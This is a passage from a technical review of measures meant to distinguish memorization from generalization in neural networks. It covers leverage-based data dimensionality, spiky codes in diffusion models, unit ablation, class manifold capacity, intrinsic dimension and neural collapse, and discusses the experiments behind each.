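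The fixed total limits what D* can show about a whole network. The average D* over T examples is the rank divided by T, whatever the network has learned. If a layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, and no hidden vector is a linear combination of the others, every example scores exactly 1, so D* cannot distinguish a memorized example from an ordinary one.

The score can also give full weight to very small differences between examples, as it did for the tenth point above. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of M before inverting it, as *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions* (2018) does. With a constant of 0.01, the tenth point's score drops from 1 to about 0.11.

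Olah also remarked that D* is closely related to an example's probability under a Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve) fitted to the activations. For a Gaussian centred on zero with covariance M/T, the log-probability of hᵢ is a constant minus (T/2)D*ᵢ. A high D* therefore means that the hidden vector is unusual compared with the rest, but memorization may not be the cause.

### Odd-looking digits

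Olah tried the measure on a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Most training images had roughly the same D*, with a few outliers at both ends. The highest scores were almost 100 times the typical value, and the images with those scores tended to look strange. If Olah used all 60,000 MNIST training images, the average D* was at most 512/60,000, or about 0.0085. A score 100 times that would be close to the ceiling of 1, meaning that the image had nearly a whole dimension to itself.

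Olah called the result "far from conclusive" but found it tempting to think that the network had memorized these digits and handled them as special cases. If so, D* would be an example of mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model makes a decision for a different reason than usual. Olah did not expect all special cases to be this easy to find, since superposition could hide them.

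Marius Hobbhahn reproduced the MNIST curve with 50,000 training images and then varied almost everything about the experiment. He used gradient steps to search for the best direction for each example, which took five hours one example at a time and about a minute in parallel. If the search stops too early, the curve looks plausible but is wrong. On Olah's advice, Hobbhahn checked that the scores added up to the number of hidden units that ever become active. The leverage identity explains why they should have this total, and the closed form makes the search unnecessary.

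Some results were encouraging. Networks trained from different random starting points ranked the images similarly, with rank correlations above 0.87 (1 would mean identical rankings). Zeros scored higher on average than ones, which vary less in shape. In the autoencoder of the previous section, the curves were high and flat for small training sets and lower and sloping for large ones, as Hobbhahn had predicted. But only the change in shape is evidence about memorization, because with two hidden dimensions the scores always add up to 2, so their average must fall as the training set grows. Likewise, wider networks had higher scores on MNIST because they had more dimensions to divide among the images.

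Other results did not fit the idea that D* measures memorization:

- Hobbhahn expected misclassified training images to have low scores, on the reading that a low score marks an image the network has not learned. They were spread evenly along the curve. In networks stopped early in training, they leaned towards the high end.
- Stronger weight decay, which should discourage memorization, barely changed the curve. Its slight effect was to lower the bottom end, the opposite of what Hobbhahn expected.
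- The curve hardly changed between the random starting weights and the end of training. The untrained network also ranked the images much as the trained ones did.

The formula explains part of this. Shrinking every hidden vector by the same factor leaves D* unchanged, so weight decay can affect it only by changing the vectors' directions or relative lengths. A low score means the vector is short or lies along directions that many others share, and neither implies a wrong answer. For example, a badly written 2 that looks just like an 8 may have a hidden vector typical of an 8.

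### How much the inputs already determine

The result at initialization is the most damaging. A network with random weights has not memorized anything, so if it already gives unusual digits high scores, those scores must come largely from the images.

This can be made exact for a layer without a ReLU. If the hidden vector is h = Wx, then v·h = (Wᵀv)·x, so every direction v in the hidden space corresponds to a direction Wᵀv in the input space. A search over hidden directions therefore covers only directions already available in the input, and D* in the hidden layer can't exceed the leverage of the raw input. If W has full column rank, which requires the layer to be at least as wide as its input, the two are equal, and training can't change D* as long as W keeps that rank. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2023) gives the general rule that such a transformation leaves all leverage scores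 the same. With a bias, the same argument applies after adding a constant entry to the input.

Olah's network is less constrained than this. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and the layer has 512 units, so training can affect which input directions are kept. The ReLU also makes the layer nonlinear, so the upper limit no longer holds. Still, a random ReLU layer is a fixed function of the pixels, and a rare image will usually remain rare after passing through it. For kernel methods, which use a fixed measure of similarity instead of a trained layer, *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions* derives that leverage is, in the limit, proportional to p^(d/(2s) − 1), where p is the density of the data around a point, d the number of input dimensions and s the smoothness of the kernel. When s is greater than d/2, the exponent is negative, so isolated points have high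 leverage.

Hobbhahn's rank correlations still don't rule out an effect of training. A network might memorize a few dozen images out of thousands, and those images' scores could rise a lot without changing the overall ranking much. The change in each image's D* since initialization would be a better candidate for a signature of memorization than its final value.

The formula also omits labels, which matters because memorization in Feldman's sense concerns labels. The link between leverage and memorization is clearest in linear regression. If one example's label changes by 1 and the regression is refitted, the prediction for that example changes by exactly its leverage. At a leverage of 1, the fit passes through the example whatever its label is. Feldman and Zhang similarly describe their memorization score as an example's influence on itself. But leverage measures how easily a linear readout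 could store a label, and even a label with high leverage isn't memorized if the other examples already imply it.

*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) makes the missing part explicit. For linear regression, it estimates how much the loss on example i changes if the example is left out of training as

2eᵢ² · D*ᵢ / (1 − D*ᵢ)

where eᵢ is the residual, the gap between the label and the fitted value. An odd but correctly labelled 7 can have high leverage and a tiny residual. A neat 7 labelled as a 1 has ordinary leverage and a large residual. The formula is of little use for a network that fits every label exactly, since all its residuals are zero.

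*APEX* (2026) likewise warns against confusing atypical examples with mislabeled ones when both have high memorization scores. In an untrained network, D* could pick out only the atypical ones.

A direct test would compare D* with Feldman's memorization score for each image. Neither Olah nor Hobbhahn ran one, but *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) reports such a test for a different geometric score, which measures how well the rest of the training set covers the area around an example. The test used CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes, for which Feldman and Zhang had estimated memorization scores from 4,000 networks. In a network with 100% training accuracy and 74.3% validation accuracy, poorly covered images tended to have high memorization scores. This suggests that isolation and memorization are correlated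 on real images.

### True and shuffled labels

In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary data dimensionality on random labels. They argue that researchers often confuse how much a network's representations change during training with how useful the new features are. To measure usefulness, they compared a network's test error with that of its neural tangent kernel, a linear approximation of the network around its starting weights. A measure that tracks useful features should at least differ between networks trained on true labels and those trained on shuffled labels.

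The task had 30 inputs, each +1 or −1, but the answer depended on only eight of them. It was a sum of eight products that build on one another, such as z₇, z₂z₇ and z₀z₂z₇. The networks had four hidden layers of 2,000 units. With 20,000 training examples, test loss was 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the network trained on true labels and 6.4 for the one trained on shuffled labels. Data dimensionality, computed layer by layer, did not separate the two networks despite this large difference in generalization.

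Feature dimensionality, which is calculated from the weights instead of the hidden vectors, gave contradictory results. In the first layer, the network trained on true labels had the pattern that Göring and colleagues expected of useful features, with most values near zero and a few larger ones. The network trained on shuffled labels did not. In the final layer, shuffled labels produced that pattern and true labels produced a diffuse spread. With only 100 training examples, the final-layer patterns looked alike, though test loss was 6.3 for true labels and 9.5 for shuffled ones. Rescaling the network's output also shifted the values towards zero.

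Two other families of measures did no better. One tracks how far the tangent kernel moves during training. It separated true from shuffled labels at around 3,000 examples on the same task, but changing the output scale removed the difference while hardly affecting test error. The other counts how many of the last layer's main directions are needed to reproduce the network's output, and it failed on both this task and CIFAR-10. When Göring and colleagues instead counted the directions needed to reproduce the true function, the measure did predict test error, but this requires knowing the right answers, which a signature should not need.

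The experiment did not include D*, and Göring and colleagues note that there is no standard way to extend these measures from autoencoders to large classifiers. But the leverage identity suggests that D* would also have difficulty distinguishing the two networks. With 100 examples and 2,000 units, every example would probably score 1 under either set of labels. With 20,000 examples, the average could not exceed 0.1 in either network, so any difference would have to lie in how the scores are distributed.

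### Spiky and balanced codes

Diffusion models provide the strongest positive case, the "spiky" representations that Zhang and colleagues found for memorized images. The formula of their two-layer network shows how these arise:

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁ᵀx)

Without weight decay, and with any two training images more than 90° apart, the memorizing solution has columns rᵢxᵢ in both W₁ and W₂, where xᵢ is a training image, rᵢ² = 1/(‖xᵢ‖² + σ²), and σ is the noise level. When the input is a noisy copy of image i, unit i computes its dot product with the stored image, which is large. The other units' dot products are negative as long as the noise is mild, so the ReLU sets them to zero. The output is the stored image, slightly dimmed, without any of the noise at right angles to it.

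In the generalizing solution, each well-separated group of images has its own block of units. A noisy image activates all of its group's block and leaves the other blocks at zero. The code is balanced because the proof rotates the columns so that the average image of a group activates all units in its block equally, which keeps each unit safely above zero.

The standard deviation, used as the measure of spikiness, depends on how many units share the activity. In a hidden vector of length 10 with 100 units, the standard deviation is 0.995 if one unit has the value 10 and the rest are zero. It is 0.71 if 50 units share the activity equally, and zero if all 100 do. A longer vector also has a higher standard deviation, so the measure partly reflects length. Length can't fully explain why the measure works, though, because other measures worked about as well, including one that ignores length.

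Unlike D*, spikiness depends on how an image's representation is spread across individual units. If we replace the column that stores an image with four copies at half the strength, in both W₁ and W₂, the network computes the same outputs with the same weight norm and D* is still 1, but the image now activates four units at half the height. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such solutions exist. In their experiments, three common training methods all found the sparse solution, which they attribute to a bias in how these methods take steps. When they used images that overlapped more than the theorem allows, the network learned something close to a set of perpendicular directions spanning the images, and the theory no longer guarantees one unit per image.

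A spiky code also doesn't show that an image was in the training set. In the small memorizing network, unseen test images had spiky codes too, because each partly matched a few stored images. The network's output looked like training data and lost what was particular to the test image. Spikiness seems to reflect how the network solves its task, by using stored examples to process the input.

The detector for large models adds mild noise to a generated image, runs the model on it without a text prompt, and takes the activations of one intermediate layer. It keeps each channel's highest value across the image and flags the image as memorized if the standard deviation of these values is above a threshold. On a transformer trained on part of ImageNet, the detector scored 0.995 (where 0.5 is guessing) and caught 91% of memorized images at a false alarm rate of 1%. On a CIFAR-10 model, it scored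 0.998 and caught 98%. Results on Stable Diffusion were similar, and the test took less than a tenth of a second per image.

Part of this success comes from how the test images were chosen. For ImageNet and CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues scored each generated image's similarity to its nearest training image. They labelled the generated image memorized if the score was above 0.9 and generalized if it was below 0.5. They left out images in between, such as partial copies, which are presumably the hardest to classify. For Stable Diffusion, they used prompts that other researchers had collected for triggering either copying or new images.

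Two further experiments support the proposed mechanism. Near a memorized image, small changes to Stable Diffusion's input moved its output almost entirely along the direction of that image, as the theory predicts for a stored column. Zhang and colleagues also tried to change the style of generated images by adding a vector to the hidden activations. As the vector grew, new images changed smoothly, while memorized ones changed little at first and then abruptly.

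### Removing single directions

D* finds a direction in which an example stands out, but later layers may not use that direction. Earlier work tested what networks use by disabling parts of them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set randomly chosen units to zero, one after another, and recorded how training accuracy fell. They expected memorizing networks to lose accuracy sooner, because storing separate examples takes more of a network's capacity than storing a rule, so zeroing a random unit is more likely to do damage.

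"On the importance of single directions for generalization" reports experiments on networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with varying shares of shuffled labels. As units were removed, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true ones, though the order of the curves did not always match the share of shuffled labels. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding random noise to all units had a similar effect, so the result did not depend on removing individual units.

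Morcos and colleagues then removed the most obvious confound by training 200 networks of the same design on the true CIFAR-10 labels. The five that generalized best withstood the damage better than the five that generalized worst. But the researchers had varied the learning rate across networks to get a range of test errors, and this may have affected both fragility and generalization.

As a practical test, they trained 192 networks with 96 combinations of settings and measured each network's robustness by the area under its accuracy curve. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. In repeated random draws of 48 combinations, the most robust one had the highest test accuracy only 13% of the time, but it was among the top five 83% of the time. On average, its test accuracy was about one percentage point below the best in the draw. Robustness also began to fall during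 training at about the point where training and test loss diverged, so it could help decide when to stop training.

But common training techniques can change this measure. Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step, and a network can adapt by keeping spare copies of what it has stored. Networks trained with dropout on shuffled labels withstood the removal of units up to roughly the share that dropout had switched off, then failed quickly, so removing only a few units would not have revealed the memorization. Batch normalization, which rescales the activations within each batch of examples, made networks more robust even on true labels. Fragility is therefore hard to compare between networks trained in different ways.

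Morcos and colleagues also found that a unit's selectivity (how strongly it prefers one class) is a poor predictor of its importance. On MNIST, the correlation between selectivity and the damage from removing the unit was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. The network may hardly need a unit that responds to a single class, even though such a unit may look like a stored category.

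They cautioned that the method still needed validation on more complicated data. Later results give reason to doubt single measures in general. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) tested eight measures by counting how often, in a pair of networks, the one with the lower value had the larger gap between training and test performance. None was reliable across settings. For one type of image network trained without batch normalization, even the best measure put 16.2% of the pairs in the wrong order.

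## How the points of one class spread out inside a network

Maximal data dimensionality and spikiness describe one example at a time. A classifier's output depends on whether its last layers can separate whole classes. This depends on the shape of each class manifold, which is the cloud of hidden vectors that all inputs of one class produce at one layer. For example, cats are easier to separate from dogs when the cat cloud is small and far from the dog cloud than when it is large and overlaps with it.

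### Capacity, radius, dimension and centre correlation

*On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Stephenson, Padhy et al., 2021) described class manifolds with four numbers. One, capacity, measures how well a layer separates the classes, and the other three help explain capacity.

Suppose a layer has N units, and each of the P classes in the data gets a random sign, plus or minus, that all its points share. A hyperplane is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in a plane. When P is small compared with N, a hyperplane can separate the plus classes from the minus classes for nearly all of the 2ᴾ possible sign assignments, but when P is large, it can do so for almost none. Capacity is the number of classes per dimension, P/N, at which this changes.

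If every class is a single point, the capacity is 2, a classical result about separating points. Stephenson and colleagues used 50 images per class. If those images had nothing in common, a hyperplane would have to sort 50 unrelated points for each class, and the capacity would drop to 2/50 = 0.04. Separating a hundred such classes would therefore take about 2,500 dimensions, compared with 50 for a hundred single points.

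The radius and dimension describe only the part of a cloud that matters for separating it. For a given choice of signs, the best hyperplane presses against certain points of each cloud, and a weighted average of those points is the cloud's anchor point. With different signs, or other clouds in different positions, the anchor point moves. Let s be the anchor point measured from the centre of its class, ŝ the same vector scaled to length 1, and t a vector of random bell-curve numbers that stands for the influence of the other classes. Then

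R² = average of ‖s‖²

D = average of (t·ŝ)²

The radius R measures how far the anchor points lie from the class centre, relative to the centre's distance from the origin. The manifold dimension D is the average of (t·ŝ)², which would be 1 if the anchor point always lay in the same direction and 10 if it could align with t anywhere in a ten-dimensional space. Centre correlation is the average absolute correlation between pairs of class centres, and it is low when the classes lie in different directions.

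For ball-shaped clouds in random positions, the theory gives the capacity α as

1/α = [(a² + 1)Φ(a) + aφ(a)] / (1 + R²), with a = R√D

where φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a and Φ(a) the area to its left. A radius of 1 and a dimension of 10 give a capacity of about 0.18. Halving the radius raises it to 0.36, and halving the dimension raises it to 0.33. Real clouds aren't balls and their centres are correlated, so Stephenson and colleagues used a more general version of the theory. They checked it by lowering the number of dimensions until a hyperplane could separate only half of the random sign choices, and the two capacities agreed well.

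### The same images under two sets of labels

Stephenson and colleagues trained VGG-16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100 after shuffling half of the training labels. They used no weight decay and trained until the network had fitted more than 99% of the labels or reached 1,000 epochs. They then computed the four measures at every layer. For the images with shuffled labels, they did this twice, grouping the images once by the shuffled labels used in training and once by their true labels, which the network had never received for those images. Both analyses use the same images and the same network, so any difference must come from the grouping. This avoids much of the difficulty of comparing a network trained on true labels with one trained on random labels.

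At the epoch with the highest test accuracy, the images with shuffled labels still clustered by their true class. When they were grouped by true class, their capacity rose through the deeper layers while their radius and dimension fell, as with unseen test images. Their capacity stayed near the floor of 0.04 at every layer when they were grouped by shuffled label instead. The network also assigned many of these images to their true class at this stage, although every training step pushed it towards the shuffled label.

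By the end of training, the network had memorized the shuffled labels. From the second-to-last convolutional layer onward, the capacity of the shuffled grouping had risen sharply, and its radius and dimension had fallen. In the same layers, the true grouping had lost capacity since the best epoch. The early layers had hardly changed and still arranged mislabelled images by what they actually showed.

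The pattern held for two other image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, and for a range of shuffled fractions. In ResNet-18, the shuffled grouping stayed at the floor in all but the final two layers. But on artificial data made of overlapping spheres, a network with five hidden layers began to separate the shuffled groups after its second layer. Memorization may therefore occur late in image networks because images share useful patterns that the early layers can learn, rather than because of depth itself.

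Stephenson and colleagues also explain why the shuffled labels have so little effect early in training. The gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, contains a term that depends on the labels. For the weight from hidden unit β to class c, this term is the average, over the images labelled c, of how far each image moves unit β from its usual activity. Photographs of cats tend to move a unit in the same direction, so their contributions add up. Images that share only a random label move it in different directions, so their contributions mostly cancel, and they cancel more completely as the dataset grows. Correctly labelled images therefore dominate this term at the starting weights. This explains when memorization happens, but Stephenson and colleagues leave open why it appears suddenly in the last layers. The early layers received gradients of normal size, so a lack of training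 signal isn't the reason.

### Undoing memorization

If the last layers hold the memorized labels, changing only those layers should undo the memorization. Stephenson and colleagues took the fully trained VGG-16 and rewound the weights of a single layer to their values at an earlier epoch. Rewinding the last convolutional layer restored test accuracy to more than 90% of its peak during training, even though the three layers after it kept their final weights. Rewinding an early layer did not have this effect. In AlexNet, rewinding the last layer recovered a large part of the lost accuracy. In ResNet-18, rewinding the final layer worked best when it went all the way back to the layer's random starting weights.

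This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the class manifolds predicted where an intervention would work. But the prediction relied on knowing the true labels of the mislabelled images. Someone with only the training labels would see the classes separate well at the end of the network, just as they would in a network trained without label noise, so the useful clue would be the depth at which the classes become separable.

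### Manifold dimension and double descent

Stephenson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100 with 10% of the labels randomized. As width increased, test error fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent. The manifold dimension of the test images at the end of training followed the same pattern, while radius and centre correlation each changed steadily in one direction. This suggests that networks near the interpolation threshold do badly because each class spreads over too many directions, rather than because the classes are larger or closer together.

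Stephenson and colleagues suggest that two effects compete. A wider layer gives each cloud more dimensions to spread into, which raises the cloud's dimension. It also leaves more room between clouds, so fewer directions of each cloud constrain the separating hyperplane, which lowers the dimension. They don't derive where one effect should overtake the other. They also computed the dimension from labelled test images, which are enough to measure test error directly, so the result is more useful for explaining double descent than for detecting it.

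### Intrinsic dimension

Another kind of dimension, intrinsic dimension, can be measured without class labels. It is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a cloud of points. A curled-up sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even though it occupies three-dimensional space. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) estimated the intrinsic dimension at each layer from the distances between neighbouring points.

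For every point i, take the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest, and compute μᵢ = r₂/r₁. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius. If the points are evenly spread over that small region, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂, so the chance that μᵢ exceeds a value x is x⁻ᵈ. The most likely d given N points is then

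d = N / Σᵢ ln μᵢ

On a line, half of the points have a second neighbour at least twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, half have a second neighbour at least 7% further away than the first. Estimating dimension from these distances works on curved clouds of points, but with limited data the estimates are too low once the true dimension passes about 20.

Ansuini and colleagues measured 14 image networks trained on ImageNet. In nearly all of them, the intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers and then fell steadily. For the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120, about a fifth to two-fifths of the way through the network. In the last hidden layer it was between 12 and 25, although these layers have 512 to 4,096 units. The points lie on strongly curved surfaces, since the estimated intrinsic dimension in VGG-16's last hidden layer was about 18, while a flat subspace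 needed about 200 dimensions to capture 90% of the variance.

Networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer also made fewer errors on test images, with a correlation of 0.94. The dimension came from training images alone, which makes it attractive as a signature. But the correlation is based on only 14 networks, and newer designs tend to be better in several ways at once. All 14 were good networks trained on true labels, so the result doesn't show that the dimension would identify one that generalizes poorly.

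In an untrained VGG-16, the intrinsic dimension stayed flat across the layers, so the rise and fall come from training. Maximal data dimensionality failed the same kind of check on MNIST, and the flat-subspace measure failed it here, with much the same profile before and after training. Ansuini and colleagues also trained a small network on MNIST with shuffled labels. The dimension fell from layer to layer with true labels, but with shuffled labels it grew considerably in the second half of the network and came close to the maximum possible in the output layer. They conclude that researchers could recognize such a network without a test set by a large increase in dimension in its final layers. The experiment used only one small network, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

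Stephenson and colleagues found that manifold dimension fell in the last layers as the network memorized. This seems to conflict with the result above, but manifold dimension depends on which points of a labelled class press against a separating hyperplane, while intrinsic dimension depends on the spacing of neighbouring points. If a cloud of points shrinks to a thousandth of its size, it becomes far easier to separate, but r₂/r₁ and therefore the intrinsic dimension stay the same.

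Intrinsic dimension also changes for reasons unrelated to memorization. Ansuini and colleagues added a random amount of brightness to each MNIST image, which stretched the data along one direction and lowered the estimate for the raw images from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still reached about 98% accuracy, but its dimension now rose across the early layers before it fell, presumably because those layers removed the brightness differences. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) notes that multiplying one coordinate by a large factor can lower the estimate to 1, whatever the true dimension. On that paper's artificial data, the dimension fell steadily with depth. The estimate can also rise slowly late in training without much overfitting, as it did in the last hidden layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 after an initial drop.

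*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) measured dimension in the space of input images instead. Its class manifolds are regions of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. The method searches for these images in random flat slices of the input space, and a region has few dimensions if the search succeeds only in slices with many. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, shuffling the labels made these regions lower-dimensional, the opposite of what Ansuini and colleagues found in hidden layers. The two results are compatible, since a network that fits random labels might be confident only in narrow regions of input space while its hidden vectors vary in many directions. The claim that memorizing networks have higher-dimensional representations therefore needs to specify which points and which layer it refers to before it can be tested.

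### Neural collapse

Near the end of training, class manifolds often become very simple. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this state in 2020 and named it neural collapse. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, list its four properties, all of which concern the last hidden layer:

1. All training examples of a class have the same hidden vector, the class mean.
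2. Measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths and are as far apart as possible, with the same angle between every pair.
3. The output weights for each class point in the same direction as its class mean.
4. The network assigns an input to the class whose mean is nearest.

For K classes, the cosine of the angle between two class means is −1/(K − 1). The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and the means of four form a tetrahedron. With ten classes, the angle is about 96°.

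In Stephenson's terms, every manifold in this arrangement has a radius of zero. Papyan and colleagues suggested that the arrangement improves generalization. It can arise even when the labels are meaningless, although it looks like what a network would produce if it had learned what the members of each class have in common. A simplified model shows why this happens.

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed to ignore how a network computes its last hidden layer and to treat the hidden vectors themselves as freely adjustable numbers. The idea is that a large enough network can send each training image to almost any point. In Zhu and colleagues' version, with K classes of n examples each, training minimizes

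(1/Kn) Σ CE(Wh + b, y) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

The sum is over all training examples, each with a hidden vector h and label y. CE is the cross-entropy loss, W and b are the output weights and biases, and H contains all the hidden vectors. The other terms penalize large values, as weight decay does.

If W and b are fixed, each hidden vector appears only in its own loss term and its own penalty, so two examples with the same label have the same minimization problem. That problem has a single solution, because the loss is convex in h and adding the penalty makes the objective strictly convex. Both examples therefore end up at the same point, which gives the first property. The equal angles come from the symmetry between classes, since each class has to be separated from all the others while keeping the vectors as short as possible overall. Zhu and colleagues proved that if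 the classes are equally large and the layer has at least K dimensions, every optimal solution is collapsed. With more than K dimensions, there are no other local minima where training could get stuck.

The formula doesn't include the images. It uses the labels only to divide the images into groups of equal size, and shuffling the labels doesn't change those sizes. A cat and a lorry with the same random label therefore have the same best hidden vector, just as two cats do under the true labels. Zhu and colleagues trained large networks on randomly generated labels and found that collapse persisted, as predicted.

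Neural collapse on the training set therefore fails the random-label test. Mixon and colleagues claim only that collapse helps a classifier generalize if the hidden layer it is built on already does. When only the training labels are known, the measures of Stephenson and colleagues can't distinguish memorization from generalization at the last layer of a fully collapsed network. The radius there is zero and the capacity is at its maximum, whether the labels are true or random.

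### Collapse on training data and on test data

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) argues that much of the confusion comes from not specifying whether training or test data collapse. It considers only the first property of neural collapse and distinguishes three versions. In train collapse, all training examples of a class converge to one point. In weak test collapse, every new input lands on one of K points, but not necessarily the one for its class. In strong test collapse, every new input lands on the point for its class.

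One can build a network that collapses perfectly on its training set but gives random answers to everything else. Weak test collapse doesn't guarantee good answers either. Strong test collapse does, but its definition requires collapse for training sets of any size, so a network trained on ten images would have to classify new images as accurately as any classifier could. Train collapse also isn't necessary for generalization. Networks that pass through a huge dataset less than once never fit their training data closely enough to collapse, yet they can generalize as well as networks that do collapse.

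Hui and colleagues measured collapse by dividing the average squared distance of points from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from their common centre. They trained several kinds of image network on five datasets until the training loss was nearly zero. The ratio usually fell to almost zero on training images, but never on test images.

Training and test collapse can move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, larger training sets gave tighter test clusters but looser training clusters. They stopped each run at a fixed, very low loss, and expect that training forever would remove the difference between the training clusters. But real training always stops at some point, and comparing two of these networks by their training collapse would have favoured the one with less data and worse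 test accuracy.

Collapse can also remove information the network would need for another task. Hui and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to separate CIFAR-10 objects from animals, saved it at several stages, and trained each saved version further to recognize eight individual classes. The more collapsed the starting network was, the worse it did on the eight-class task. A fully collapsed network maps all animals to one point in its last hidden layer, so nothing in that layer distinguishes a cat from a horse. Yet it may well have learned a rule that generalizes for the original task.

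### Separating collapse from generalization in time

Because grokking delays generalization, it offers another test. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps and followed two quantities in its last hidden layer. One measures clustering:

NCC = Σ (V_c + V_c′) / (2‖m_c − m_c′‖²), summed over all pairs of different classes

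Here m_c is the mean hidden vector of class c, and V_c is the sum of squared distances of its training examples from that mean. A low value means tight, well-separated clusters. The other quantity is relative flatness, a version of loss curvature adjusted so that certain rescalings inside the network don't affect it. Despite its name, a low value means a flat loss surface.

The clustering measure and relative flatness both dropped sharply when the network began to generalize. But the clustering measure had already started to fall while the network was only memorizing, so its initial decline did not indicate generalization. Relative flatness stayed high until generalization began.

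Timing alone can't show whether either property is needed, so Han and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a modified loss that rewarded loose clusters. The clustering measure rose throughout most of training and the angles between class means drifted away from the ideal, yet validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out images) was unaffected, at about 78%. This is unsurprising because, with ten classes and 512 hidden units, the output weights respond to at most ten directions. Points can spread along at least 502 others without changing any answer.

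The intervention worked only in a narrow range of reward strengths. A reward ten times stronger made training unstable, and one ten times weaker had little effect. Han and colleagues also tried adding random crops and flips of the training images, a standard technique that raised accuracy to 94%. With these added, no reward strength they tried loosened the clusters without damaging the network. The experiment shows that a network can generalize without collapse, but not that the best-performing networks do so.

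In the opposite experiment, Han and colleagues rewarded sharp solutions. CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed around 60% while the reward was active. When they removed it at epoch 200, accuracy rose to the normal level, a delayed improvement that resembles grokking. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was about 38% with the reward and 43% without it. They conclude that flatness is necessary for generalization, though elsewhere they write "potentially necessary". A network with 60% accuracy on ten classes still generalizes considerably, so the results better support the view that sharpness impairs generalization than the view that flatness is strictly required.

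The formula they used for relative flatness also complicates the conclusion. For one training example, it is

‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − Σ p_c²)

where W is the output weights, h the hidden vector, and p_c the probability the network gives to class c. The bracket is zero when the network is certain of its answer and large when it is undecided. Rewarding sharpness therefore also rewards indecision, which works directly against the ordinary loss. Han and colleagues discuss this conflict and had to limit the size of the weights to keep training stable. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the conflict itself instead of from the shape of the loss surface.

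They also proved that neural collapse leads to flatness. If k classes have collapsed, with class means at distance M from their centre and output weights equal to s times those means, relative flatness is at most about

s²k³M⁴ · exp(−sM²k/(k − 1))

For ten classes and M = 1, the bound is about 1.5 at s = 10 and below 0.0001 at s = 20. As training continues, s tends to grow because larger outputs lower the loss, so the loss surface flattens. Han and colleagues use this to explain why flatness and collapse often occur together.

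But the proof uses only the training data and doesn't require the labels to be true. Networks can also collapse on random labels, and the same bound then applies. A network that has memorized random labels and predicts them with very high confidence should therefore be flat by this measure. Han and colleagues acknowledge that flatness isn't sufficient for generalization. Their theory also requires the training examples' hidden vectors to be representative of those of new inputs, and in their experiments this improved only as the networks began to generalize. Without that condition, relative flatness, much like collapse, doesn't reliably distinguish memorization from generalization.

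### Held-out data and earlier layers

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, defend a link between collapse and generalization, but for the whole population of possible inputs rather than the training set. Take a class c and a rival class k. Let m be the distance from the mean of class c to the boundary between the two classes, and V the variance of class c over all possible inputs. Ignoring biases, the chance that an input from class c lands on the wrong side is at most

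1 / (1 + m²/V)

Adding this up over all rival classes gives an upper bound on the test error. The bound is loose. With ten classes and every boundary three standard deviations away, it is 90%, and at ten standard deviations it is about 9%. Still, it shows why tight clusters of unseen inputs should help if the class means lie on the correct sides of the boundaries.

Sakamoto and Sato also bounded the gap between the variance on the training set and the variance over the population. The gap shrinks as the number of examples per class grows, but it can be large when the layers have large weights. The bound is therefore consistent with the random-label case, where the training examples of a class can gather tightly at one point but new inputs with the same label can't, because they have nothing in common.

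In one set of grokking experiments, a four-layer network learned MNIST from unusually large starting weights. Well after the network had fitted the training set, the within-class variance of the training images inside the network fell as test accuracy rose. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. The accompanying theory predicts this delay, because the time needed to fit the training set doesn't depend on weight decay, while the time needed for the variance to collapse grows as weight decay gets weaker.

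Han and colleagues, in contrast, saw clustering begin during memorization. The two studies used different tasks and different measures. Sakamoto and Sato divide the within-class variance by the squared length of the longest hidden vector, while Han and colleagues divide it by the squared distances between class means. If the means move apart as the network fits its training data, Han and colleagues' measure falls even when the clusters don't tighten. This could explain the disagreement, but nobody seems to have computed both measures on the same runs.

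Measuring the strong version of collapse on held-out data requires labelled test examples, which could be used to measure test accuracy directly. Hui and colleagues add that any network with fewer test errors is likely to have less scattered test points, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence about the mechanism. Their weak version requires no labels, because it finds the K points by clustering the hidden vectors, but a network can score well on it and still put inputs in the wrong clusters.

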